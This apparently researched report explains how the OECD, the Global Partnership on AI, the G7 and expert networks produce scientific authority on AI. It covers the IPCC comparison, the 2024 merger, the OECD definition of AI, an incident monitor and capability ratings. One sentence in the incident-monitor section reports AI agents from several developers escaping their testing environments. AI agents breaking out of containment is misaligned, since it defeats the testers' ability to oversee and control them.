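# Scientific authority on AI outside the United Nations: the OECD, the G7 and independent research networks

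## What makes a body a scientific authority on AI?

Governments take much of their expert advice on artificial intelligence (AI) from international bodies, many of which are outside the United Nations. Some belong to groups of mostly rich countries. Others are networks of government offices that test AI models, or self-organised networks of researchers. Such a body becomes a scientific authority when governments accept its statements of fact as a basis for decisions, although nothing obliges them to.

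Governments need such bodies because ministers have to decide whether to fund, buy, license or restrict a technology whose developers hold the best evidence about it. A few companies know how they trained their most capable models, what their internal tests found and what customers do with the products. Outsiders mostly see what those companies choose to publish. Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, in 2025, yet very little evidence exists on something as basic as the mix of purposes people use these models for.

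No single body has the standing to speak for everyone about what the evidence on AI shows. Bommasani notes that some experts expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others see it as an important but otherwise normal technology.

### Assessments, and what they are not

A scientific authority typically produces assessments, in which experts gather the existing research on a question and set out what is known, what is disputed and what is still unknown. They do not make rules. In a 2007 comparison of eight environmental assessment programmes, a US National Academies committee added that the experts answer questions decision-makers actually have. The committee also treated an assessment as more a process than a document, because some produce no report and the deliberation can influence officials as much as the text does.

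An example shows how an assessment differs from a model test, a standard and a policy recommendation. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rule since revoked. A model test produces new evidence about what one such model can do. An assessment would inform officials about how well training computation predicts danger, which researchers dispute. Bommasani finds that some defend such thresholds if regulators design them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. A standard would specify how to count the operations, and a policy recommendation would advise keeping, moving or scrapping the threshold.

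One organisation can issue several kinds of output, including advice and accounts of the evidence, which makes its authority harder to judge. A government may trust its account of the evidence and still ignore its advice.

Bommasani also distinguishes synthesis, which sets out the evidence and the disagreements, from consensus formation, in which experts work towards a shared position through debate. Writing before the UN set up its own panel, he found good synthesis on AI but a "complete void" in consensus formation, which he wants NeurIPS to fill.

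### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The National Academies committee thought it close to unworkable to judge an assessment by its effect on decisions, because officials weigh costs and politics alongside the science, nobody can isolate the assessment's contribution, and a fair verdict may take decades. Scholars therefore look for properties that make influence more likely.

The usual three come from research on environmental assessments. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, define them from the point of view of whoever is meant to use the information:

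- Credibility is whether the user finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users can't check this themselves, so they go by proxies such as who took part, the organisation's track record, and whether interests seem to have driven the result.
- Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the user faces, at the right scale and at the right time.
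- Legitimacy is whether the user thinks the process was fair and took the user's own concerns into account.

All of these are perceptions, so the same document can be accepted in London and rejected in Nairobi. Each also has a minimum, and a very high score on one does not make up for falling short on another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 contained plenty of science, but its intended audience, the governments that had joined the UN biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, participants from developing countries began to question a process that included so few of their own scientists.

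This scheme is a good checklist but remains thin as a predictive theory. It rests on a literature review, workshops with practitioners and four sets of case studies, on water in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. Contrasts within the cases offer some support for it. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district brought farmers, state managers and federal hydrologists together to build models of a shrinking aquifer. The farmers supplied the questions, the hydrologists supplied the peer review, and the models were used. Several Texas districts without those links wanted to limit pumping in the late 1990s but lacked the evidence to persuade their own voters. However, these are a handful of cases about natural resources, and Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for balancing the three properties.

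These tests are hard to balance because doing better on one often means doing worse on another. When officials help to frame the questions, the answers are more relevant but the science looks more political. Excluding officials has the opposite effects. The National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* similarly concludes that an assessment's sponsor should help to set its scope, but that the assessment loses both credibility and legitimacy once outsiders think the sponsor controls it.

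When every government must agree to a scientific summary, plain statements can be left out. In one small case in 2023, Finland tried to add to an IPCC summary that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch, *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. Unanimous agreement gives a summary a strong claim to legitimacy, but a reader who knows why the sentence is missing may trust the rest a little less.

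### How the IPCC works

Most proposals for an international scientific body on AI either copy the IPCC or deliberately depart from its model. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It assesses published research in cycles that have averaged about six years.

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts and send in their CVs. A bureau that the governments elect then selects the authors, looking for expertise but also for a mix of regions, sexes and levels of experience. It may add people known through their publications. In the sixth cycle, which ended in 2023, it chose 743 authors and editors from about 2,827 nominations, according to the IPCC (2024). The IPCC pays none of them.
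2. The authors write a first draft, and any interested expert may comment on it.
3. They revise, and add a first draft of a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time. The authors must answer every comment on the two drafts in writing, while separate review editors check that they have dealt with the substantive ones. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies.
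4. Governments send a last round of written comments on the summary alone.
5. Delegates meet for about five days, usually running through at least one night, and approve the summary line by line with the authors in the room. They then "accept" the full report as balanced and comprehensive, without going through its text.

The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 review comments for its sixth assessment cycle, of which fewer than 14,000 came in the final government round. When authors can't agree, they use standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods or describe the competing interpretations, rather than voting.

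A body's scientific authority depends heavily on who has the last word on its text. At the IPCC, that power is formally shared, since governments must agree to each line of the summary and the authors can refuse any change that the underlying report does not support. The IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue that makes the summary clearer. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter based on interviews and observation, gives a more mixed account, in which the authors' judgement limits what delegates can do but sentences still become vaguer or disappear. The IPCC's rules also let authors change the full report after its acceptance to make it consistent with the summary, so the negotiated text can lead to changes in the scientific one.

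Universal membership doesn't produce equal influence. Around 100 governments attend an IPCC approval session, and roughly 30 do most of the work. According to *The Politics of Approval*, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions in the published meeting records for the sixth cycle's three main reports. Many countries send one delegate, who cannot be in two side-meetings at once. About a third of the scientists who drafted the summaries in the last two cycles came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

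This process gives governments a text they don't expect to reopen when they negotiate climate treaties. But it takes time and tends to pull conclusions towards the middle. Critics whom Bommasani cites argue that the search for consensus favours expected outcomes, for which good numbers exist, and plays down extreme ones. That matters more for AI than for climate, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

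### Would the model suit AI?

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, gave the debate its most useful typology. They describe four institutions that governments might build:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would work towards expert consensus on opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, with the UN's civil aviation agency as one precedent;
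- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would spread access to advanced systems, as Gavi does with vaccines;
- an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers shared computing power and access to models, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

Only the commission's main job would be to state facts, and Ho and colleagues had reservations about it. They worried mainly that research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse, whereas a single recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers and 234 scientists from 66 countries. If states nominate the experts and the field is not mature, political interests can influence the experts more easily. Ho and colleagues therefore suspected that a commission designed for broad representation might fail to reach consensus, and suggested that the pace of AI might call for scientific panels with less institutional weight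 and political authority.

Several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose products any such body would examine, so their preference for a lighter panel deserves scrutiny. Their argument that the literature is thin holds regardless of who employed them, though it weakens as the literature grows. One co-author, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, soon led a panel close to the one they preferred.

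### The bodies compared

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries that works through research, peer review and non-binding standards. Its expert groups on AI advise committees of government officials.

The Global Partnership on AI started in 2020 as a separate club of governments with its own working groups of researchers. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work.

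The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The G7 has no permanent staff, and its presidency rotates every year. Its Hiroshima Process, begun in 2023, led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

The International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment that the UK commissioned after hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN.

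AI institutes, often called AI safety or security institutes, are government offices that test advanced models. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Researchers also form their own groups, without a government commissioning the work. Bommasani regards recent policy papers by researchers from many institutions as steps towards consensus on particular topics among smaller coalitions of experts.

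The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve as individuals.

| Body | Who gave the mandate | Who chooses the experts | Who pays | Do governments approve the text? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (for comparison) | Two UN agencies and their member governments | Elected bureau, mainly from government nominations | Governments, through voluntary contributions; authors unpaid | Yes, the summary line by line | Large assessments every five to seven years, plus special reports |
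| OECD, with the Global Partnership | Member governments | OECD staff, drawing on nominations by governments and interest groups | Member governments, through dues and grants | Often: official committees clear reports for release | Reports, data, non-binding principles |
| G7 | Leaders and ministers | Each government sends its own officials | The presidency and each delegation | Yes, all of it, by consensus | Declarations, voluntary codes |
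| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate the advisory panel | UK government | No: the panel comments, the writers decide | A full assessment, with shorter updates |
| The Network | Governments that have AI institutes | Each institute sends its own staff | Each government funds its own institute | No joint approval, but the institutes are themselves government offices | Joint tests, shared methods |
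| Researchers' groups | Themselves | The organisers | Universities, foundations, sometimes governments | No | Papers, statements, research agendas |
| UN panel | UN General Assembly | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints | UN resources and voluntary contributions | No | A yearly summary report |

G7 governments approve every word they publish, as IPCC delegates do, but their texts don't rest on a thousand-page scientific report that negotiators can be held to. The International AI Safety Report has the scientific text but not the governments' approval. Its writers can therefore keep a blunt sentence that one government dislikes, but a minister in that government can truthfully say that the country never agreed to it.

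## Why did the Global Partnership on AI merge with the OECD?

In 2018 Canada and France set out to create an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for AI. The result was the Global Partnership on AI, a looser body that lasted only four years on its own before merging with the OECD. The immediate cause of the merger was that the agreement under which the OECD housed the Partnership's secretariat was running out, and the members could not agree on a new one. But the Partnership also had older problems over who controlled the experts, who paid for their work and what that work was for. These problems make the Partnership a useful test of whether governments can copy the IPCC for AI.

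### The panel that Canada and France wanted

Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron announced the plan on 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit. Their governments released a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence that December at a G7 conference in Montreal, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

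Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them. It would draw on scientists, companies, civil society and governments, and track AI work at the OECD, the UN and elsewhere to find gaps. Its scope was very wide, running from technical advances and economic change to human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity. The suggested themes included access to data, the future of work, trust, and "Equity, Responsibility and Public Good".

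The panel resembled the IPCC less closely than its name implied. The IPCC has written rules on who drafts, reviews and approves its reports, but the panel's mandate included no such rules. The panel's analysis was also meant to "guide AI policy development", whereas IPCC authors set out options without recommending any.

Critics immediately objected to the comparison with the IPCC. In *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI" Will Only Set Back Global Cooperation on AI*, Chivot (2018) argued that the climate model suits questions with an objective answer, but could not settle ethical disputes or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in exchange for technical progress. She also uses much of the article to argue for more AI investment and lighter European data rules, so her opposition to a new international body is no surprise. Her point was fair, though, because several of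 the panel's themes concerned values as much as evidence. It applies less to themes like the future of work, where researchers can at least measure what happens to jobs.

### Why the United States resisted, and why it joined

BetaKit's *Canada, France governments announce Declaration of the International Panel on AI* reported that by May 2019 Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest in the panel. The United States had not. When G7 leaders met in Biarritz later that year, every member except the United States backed the panel, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024).

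The United States objected to the Global Partnership on AI before changing its mind in May 2020. The Trump administration had argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to the Associated Press's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reports that the administration had also worried the group would conflict with the OECD's framework, a set of AI principles that OECD members and several other countries had adopted a year earlier. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) mentions a fear of damage to American technology firms, even though the group could not bind or regulate anyone.

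Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, began to present the Partnership as a democratic answer to Chinese surveillance technology and Chinese influence over technical standards. The other G7 governments also narrowed the Partnership's scope. Kratsios told the Associated Press that "we worked very hard" to ensure it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

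Brookings adds that the United States pushed for the OECD to host the new body, with the OECD's principles as its foundation. It also says the name changed from International Panel to Global Partnership because the administration disliked any association with the IPCC and climate change. That explanation fits the politics of the time, but the account was written four years later, and the press reports of May 2020 do not include it.

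At an online meeting on 28 May 2020, G7 technology ministers agreed to launch the Partnership. Kratsios helped to lead the meeting because the United States held the G7 presidency that year. Fourteen countries and the EU established the Partnership on 15 June. Seven of the countries were outside the G7: Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia.

The Partnership's purpose was already ambiguous. According to Bloomberg, Kratsios said it would study AI and provide recommendations. A day later, he told the Associated Press that it would not make policy. The two statements are compatible because recommendations aren't binding, but an expert who joined to advise governments and an official who joined to prevent new norms could each think they had got what they wanted.

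### How the Partnership worked

A Council of ministers took the partnership's major decisions. Below it, an elected Steering Committee drew up the work plans and set up working groups. Five of the committee's members came from governments and six from outside them, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD hosted the secretariat.

About 150 experts did the substantive work, in four groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two national centres supported them from the start. The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, according to its *Activity Report* (2025). Inria, a French public research institute, ran the Paris centre, which supported the group on the future of work among other duties.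 Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo at NICT, its communications research institute.

Each centre depended on funding from its own government. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists C$8.8 million, from July 2020 to September 2025, to help set up a new international non-governmental organisation for AI in Montreal. The date, city and purpose match those of CEIMIA.

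### Why it struggled

Brookings identifies three faults, and the Partnership's own papers support parts of the diagnosis.

The first reason was that Canada and France in effect controlled the partnership's substantive work, because the Montreal and Paris centres oversaw the working groups. AI institutes in other countries, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute, and the other members felt little ownership of the results. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of legitimacy, and it arose even though the member governments were broadly friendly. Canada and France were, however, also the ones paying for the centres.

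Funding was another problem. Governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's research centre, so other members' contributions could not easily reach the working groups. To attract members, the founders had also suggested that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. According to Brookings, this led to financial uncertainty, frequent staff turnover and lost momentum. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

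By 2024 the contribution to the secretariat was €54,000, according to a concept note by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024). If each of the 29 members owed that amount and all of them paid, the secretariat would have received less than €1.6 million a year. The centres also received national grants, but the other members did not control those.

Brookings suggests that the Partnership's unclear mission may have done the most harm. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European governments insisted from the outset that officials would do that at the OECD or the European Commission, and that the Partnership should supply practical tools for carrying policy out. The mismatch frustrated the experts and led to what Brookings calls "a dearth of useful outputs".

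Meanwhile, the OECD was doing much of the same work. It started its network of AI experts and its online policy observatory in 2020, the year the Partnership launched, according to the OECD's timeline of its AI work. Brookings credits the network with the kind of practical results the Partnership was meant to produce, such as a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems. Experts who wanted their work to be used moved towards the OECD.

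Participants described those years more favorably. In *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024), the Government of Slovenia, a founding member, said the Partnership had grown into a global initiative in which like-minded countries cooperate and coordinate policy on AI. It added that Slovenian experts had been active in several of the working groups' fields. Brookings also views the Partnership's diplomacy favorably, calling its growth from 15 members to 29, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among the newcomers, its most demonstrable success.

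However, neither of these points shows that the reports were sound or that anyone relied on them. Brookings names no working-group report that a government used. It also cites no interviews, gives no figures for the Partnership's actual budget, and dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early. The argument about mission is the best supported of the three, because Kratsios had publicly described the restriction before the Partnership opened.

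### The terms of the merger

According to the concept note, Canada, France and the OECD had an agreement on hosting the secretariat that was due to expire in December 2023. Negotiations on a replacement failed that year, and members extended the old arrangement by six months. A working group that began with 18 members then met five times and proposed two options. The Partnership could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD that kept the Partnership's name.

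The Partnership's Executive Council chose the joint body on 7 March 2024. On 26 June it approved the final terms, gave ministers two days to object in writing, and treated silence as consent. The hosting arrangement lapsed on 30 June. On 3 July, at a meeting in New Delhi, the OECD (2024) announced an "integrated partnership" of 44 countries: its 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

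| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A ministerial Council, with an Executive Council | A Plenary of all member governments, by consensus; ministers give direction and endorse |
| Who prepares the work plan | A Steering Committee of five government and six non-government members | A Steering Group of governments, interest groups, centres and experts, without power to decide |
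| Experts | About 150 | Over 500, in a merged network |
| Secretariat | Hosted by the OECD under a separate agreement | Part of the OECD |
| Yearly fee for a country outside the OECD | €54,000 | €20,000 |

The terms address the complaint about control by giving all members, whether or not they belong to the OECD, an "equal footing" in discussions, decisions, the work programme and the admission of new countries. The three centres keep a seat on the Steering Group and attend the Plenary as observers. The one limit on this equality is the budget. The Plenary approves its own, but that ultimately forms part of the OECD's budget, which OECD members adopt.

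A report under the Partnership's name now goes through these steps:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on it.
3. The Plenary comments on the revised outline.
4. The secretariat writes the full text, consulting the experts.
5. The Plenary approves the text and "declassifies" it, which is the OECD's term for clearing a document for publication.

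Under these terms, the secretariat drafts the text and governments approve all of it. Unlike IPCC authors, the experts have no right to refuse a change.

Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told reporters that the merger gave the partnership's work "an institutional home" and would make it cheaper for developing countries to join. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024) called the result "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which outsiders have a say. It also noted that any one member can block a newcomer, because admission is by consensus.

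### What the merged body has done

The new Plenary first met in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024, as DeMello recorded in *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*. Ministers adopted a declaration in Belgrade that December. The merger terms envisaged an annual statement or declaration from the Council, but the Belgrade declaration is the latest listed in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*.

Ministers from Singapore and Korea co-chaired the latest ministerial meeting, which took place in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 alongside India's AI summit and ended with a summary by the co-chairs (2026). Singapore does not belong to the OECD, so its role as co-chair is some evidence that equal footing between OECD and non-OECD members has a practical effect.

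The summary welcomes two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, and lists the projects under way:

- wider tracking of national AI policies, with live data on computing capacity and investment;
- improvements to the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which AI developers describe their safety practices;
- analysis of emerging developments, including AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision;
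- more open-source tools for an online catalogue of ways to make AI trustworthy;
- a policy toolkit, which countries outside the Partnership are helping to write;
- a study of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors.

This is a sensible programme, and officials can probably use most of it. But it includes no assessment of the kind the IPCC produces, although the 2018 mandate had promised assessments. Much of it continues work the OECD was already doing.

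GPAI's membership is still growing. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the EU, and Egypt's accession, which Sada El-Balad reported in late November 2026, brings the number of countries to 47. Saudi Arabia attended its first Plenary as a member in June 2026, and Egypt is due to attend its first in Paris on 8 and 9 December, according to Heba El-Sayed (2026) of the Egyptian newspaper Youm7.

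A candidate must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. Countries may have other motives for applying. Croatia decided to apply in January 2026 partly because membership is a condition of joining the OECD itself, according to tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI*. More members make the Partnership more representative, but a larger membership is weak evidence of how far governments trust its experts.

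### Whether the experts gained or lost independence

Experts have less formal power than they did before the merger. People from outside government held six of the eleven seats on the old Steering Committee, which drew up the work plans. The present Steering Group only prepares proposals, and the Plenary, which consists of governments, decides on them. Working-group co-chairs, companies, unions and civil society groups can speak in the Plenary but cannot take part in its decisions. The Plenary works by consensus, so any government can hold up a report. Outsiders may never learn of the delay, because the report stays unpublished until the Plenary clears it.

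In return, the experts have a better chance of being heard. Their co-chairs now attend the same meetings as the officials who write AI policy, and Brookings expected their work to feed directly into OECD recommendations. Many of the original experts joined expecting this kind of influence. The arrangement suits experts who want their reports to change policy much better than it suits those with unwelcome findings.

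The merger terms allow the experts and the centres to run projects outside the official programme, under a separate "affiliated" brand with its own logo. Member governments get three weeks to comment on each proposal, and the Partnership's budget does not fund these projects.

The centres used this freedom in May 2026 to hold an "associated" workshop in Brazil, where 75 officials and experts from more than fifteen countries worked on ideas for the centres' next projects. The topics included AI literacy, control over national data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models. Sophie Fallaha, who directs the Montreal centre, praised the workshop as a source of concrete projects for member countries. But these projects depend on national funders, as support for the old working groups did. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*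 (2026) describes the workshop's topics as reflecting Canadian priorities, and Fallaha intends to align the centre's future work with Canada's forthcoming national AI strategy.

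## How do the OECD's expert groups work?

The merged network gives the OECD more than 500 experts, but its permanent staff, the secretariat, write the reports and member governments decide what to publish. This arrangement has worked much better for producing principles and a definition of AI, which governments well outside the OECD have taken up, than for measuring AI itself, where the OECD has struggled to keep pace with the technology.

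### From nomination to publication

The OECD describes how it chooses expert group members in its 2024 terms of reference for the network. Each member country can nominate up to two people for each group. Four standing delegations, representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community, can nominate people too. The secretariat passes the names to the group's co-chairs, who decide whom to invite. Co-chairs and staff can also bring in specialists whom nobody nominated, usually to fill a gap in expertise or balance the group. The secretariat selects the co-chairs after consulting member countries.

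According to the OECD, the members of its expert network who come from national governments are often in charge of their country's AI strategy, so expert advice and government opinion overlap from the start.

Experts are unpaid, and the OECD doesn't normally cover their travel. Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and the OECD asks members for at least two and a half hours a month in total. That minimum comes to 30 hours a year, which is enough to comment on a draft but not to write one. The OECD tells experts to set aside their employers' interests, and those with a conflict of interest can step out of a discussion or send a replacement. But the terms don't require anyone to declare interests on joining, which is a weakness in groups that include company staff.

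The Expert Group on AI Futures is a typical case. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), members discussed an idea for a survey at their first meeting and then helped to settle a list of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions. OECD staff ran the survey from August 2023, presented the results and planned how to build scenarios from them. When the group reviewed its record a year later, the OECD (2024) described the exercise as a survey of the group's own members, so the respondents had helped to write the questions.

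When a group has to agree on a text, the co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody objects. They can settle for "rough consensus", which requires the support of half the participants plus one. If the group can't reach that either, the secretariat may still write up the discussion, provided it stays neutral about the disagreement.

The secretariat then drafts the report and presents it to the Working Party on AI Governance and its parent body, the Digital Policy Committee. The working party's members are mostly national officials responsible for AI policy. Co-chairs may attend to present the work or advise. The other experts have no formal role at this stage.

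A government has little power to stop a finding inside the expert group, where it has only two nominees among many members. It has much more once the draft reaches the officials. Delegations can comment on the text, and the secretariat has reason to soften a sentence that one of them dislikes, because it needs their agreement to publish. At the last step, a government can block a report outright, as the Plenary's consensus rule allows for work under the Global Partnership's name.

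Outsiders can't easily see the groups' work. Experts aren't allowed to disclose drafts or discussions, and the published meeting summaries normally leave out who said what. The IPCC publishes drafts and comments, but the OECD does not, so readers of an OECD report can't tell whether a sentence is cautious because the experts were unsure or because a delegation objected.

### What the disclaimer means

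OECD texts differ greatly in standing. Recommendations rank highest. The OECD Council, made up of ambassadors from member countries and the European Commission, adopts them as political commitments. Committee reports rank below Recommendations. Many of the expert publications on AI are working papers or blog posts, which carry a disclaimer.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) carries a warning on its second page that it should not be taken as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, and that working papers present preliminary results. Yet all six authors were OECD staff, they thanked nine government delegations for their input, and the paper has a document number in the Partnership's committee series.

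The disclaimer means that governments allowed publication without endorsing the content, not that they had no hand in the text. This helps the OECD to publish material that no government would sign, including a variant in which AI surpasses the most capable humans by 2030. It also weakens the paper's authority, since a minister who dislikes the paper can correctly dismiss it as its authors' opinion.

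The OECD also attaches disclaimers to blog articles by outside experts. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé argue that governments often can't estimate how likely AI harms are, and should build resilience instead of waiting for better forecasts. The article appears under the OECD's logo, but the disclaimer above it makes clear that the advice is their own.

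### The AI Principles

The OECD's biggest success on AI, its 2019 Recommendation, began with an expert group. In 2018 the committee that is now the Digital Policy Committee set up an informal group with members from government, business, unions, civil society and the technical community. The group finished scoping a set of principles in February 2019, and the OECD's member countries adopted the Recommendation that May. In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and other countries outside the OECD, endorsed AI principles drawn from it.

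The OECD adopted the Recommendation three months after the expert work ended, which is very fast for an international organisation. The Recommendation consists of five values, such as transparency and safety, and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. It helped that few governments oppose any of these in general terms and that the text is not binding. The members updated it in 2024 to take account of newer technology.

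The committee liked the method enough to make it permanent, and in July 2019 it agreed to create the present network, whose mandate it has renewed every year. In 2022 it turned the expert group on national AI policies into the official working party that now oversees the other groups.

### The definition of an AI system

The Recommendation also defined an AI system, and lawmakers have used that definition more directly than anything else the OECD has written on AI. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. In November 2023 the OECD Council revised the definition to refer to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revision also added "content" to the list of outputs and adaptiveness to the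 ways systems differ.

The revised definition drops "human-defined" so that it covers systems that pick up their goals from training data. It adds "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software that follows rules a programmer wrote. It also adds "content" to make clear that it covers chatbots and image generators, which had become popular since the first version.

The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the same time. The European Commission's 2021 draft defined AI through a list of programming techniques in an annex, which would have needed constant updating. The final Act, adopted in 2024, uses the OECD's phrases almost word for word. The main difference is that under the Act a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a model that never changes after release still counts as AI.

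Influence ran in both directions. The European Parliament wrote "explicit or implicit objectives" into its version of the AI Act in June 2023, five months before the OECD Council adopted the phrase. The US Congress had already copied the OECD's 2019 wording into its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so the OECD's revision left American and European law with different definitions of AI.

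The definition is strong evidence that governments use the OECD's work, but weaker evidence of the OECD's scientific authority, because a definition isn't a finding of fact. Lawmakers benefit from using the same wording as their trading partners even if they have no opinion about how well the OECD understands the science.

### Counting incidents from the news

The OECD also tries to supply facts, partly through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard as an event in which one could plausibly have done so. The monitor finds both in news coverage, using software that picks out articles that appear to describe such events, classifies them and groups reports of the same event into one entry.

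Counting AI incidents from news reports is cheap and fast, and it doesn't depend on companies admitting to them. But it misses whatever journalists don't cover. A wrongly refused loan or benefit claim rarely makes the news, while a strange chatbot conversation often does. Countries with a small press will look safer than they are. A rising total may mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors have become more interested.

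It is also unclear what one entry represents. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé mention AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that escaped their testing environments, and they link to a single entry for all of them, filed under 8 October 2026. Someone counting entries could record one event where a safety engineer would record several. The monitor is useful for finding cases to study, but its totals are not a reliable accident rate.

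### Rating AI against human abilities

The AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released as a trial version in June 2025, rate AI on nine human abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, vision, handling objects, acting as a robot in natural surroundings, dealing with people, monitoring one's own reasoning (which the OECD calls metacognition), and acquiring and recalling knowledge. Each ability has a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 means that AI matches every aspect of the human ability.

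According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the project took five years and had a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. They wrote descriptions for each level and then looked for the highest one at which AI performed reliably. They used formal tests where good ones existed, as in language and vision, and relied on expert judgement for abilities that lack such tests, such as creativity and social interaction. Another 25 researchers reviewed the results in late 2024. The team also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release, according to its OECD technical report.

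On these scales AI had reached level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and level 2 for the other five abilities.

Comparing AI with people is useful because an official can understand "level 3 in language" more easily than a benchmark score, and because human abilities stay fairly stable while AI tests go out of date within a year or two. In *From PISA to AI*, a blog post for the launch, OECD staff asked whether they were claiming to be the only ones who know what AI can do, and answered, "In a formal context, sort of."

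The OECD acknowledges several weaknesses in its scales. Some compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so the same level can mean different things on different scales. Some abilities overlap, and the scales don't handle groups of cooperating AI systems well. Each rating describes the best AI systems available, so a single system may not have all the abilities listed.

The age of the ratings matters most. The experts fixed them in November 2024, seven months before publication. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, along with a monthly expert survey modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists. The project team said on a European Commission forum that keeping the indicators up to date was one of its two priorities for 2026. By June 2026, though, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no revised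 ratings. The published ratings therefore describe models that are two years old.

Old ratings can mislead people who use them for other purposes. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper the OECD released in May 2026, compares the nine abilities with what different occupations require. Office and administrative support came out closest to what AI can do, followed by production work, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD stressed that this wasn't a forecast of job losses. But the measure is meant to look five to ten years ahead, and if the ratings it starts from date from 2024, it will tend to understate exposure in the jobs where AI has improved fastest.

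### Grading governments

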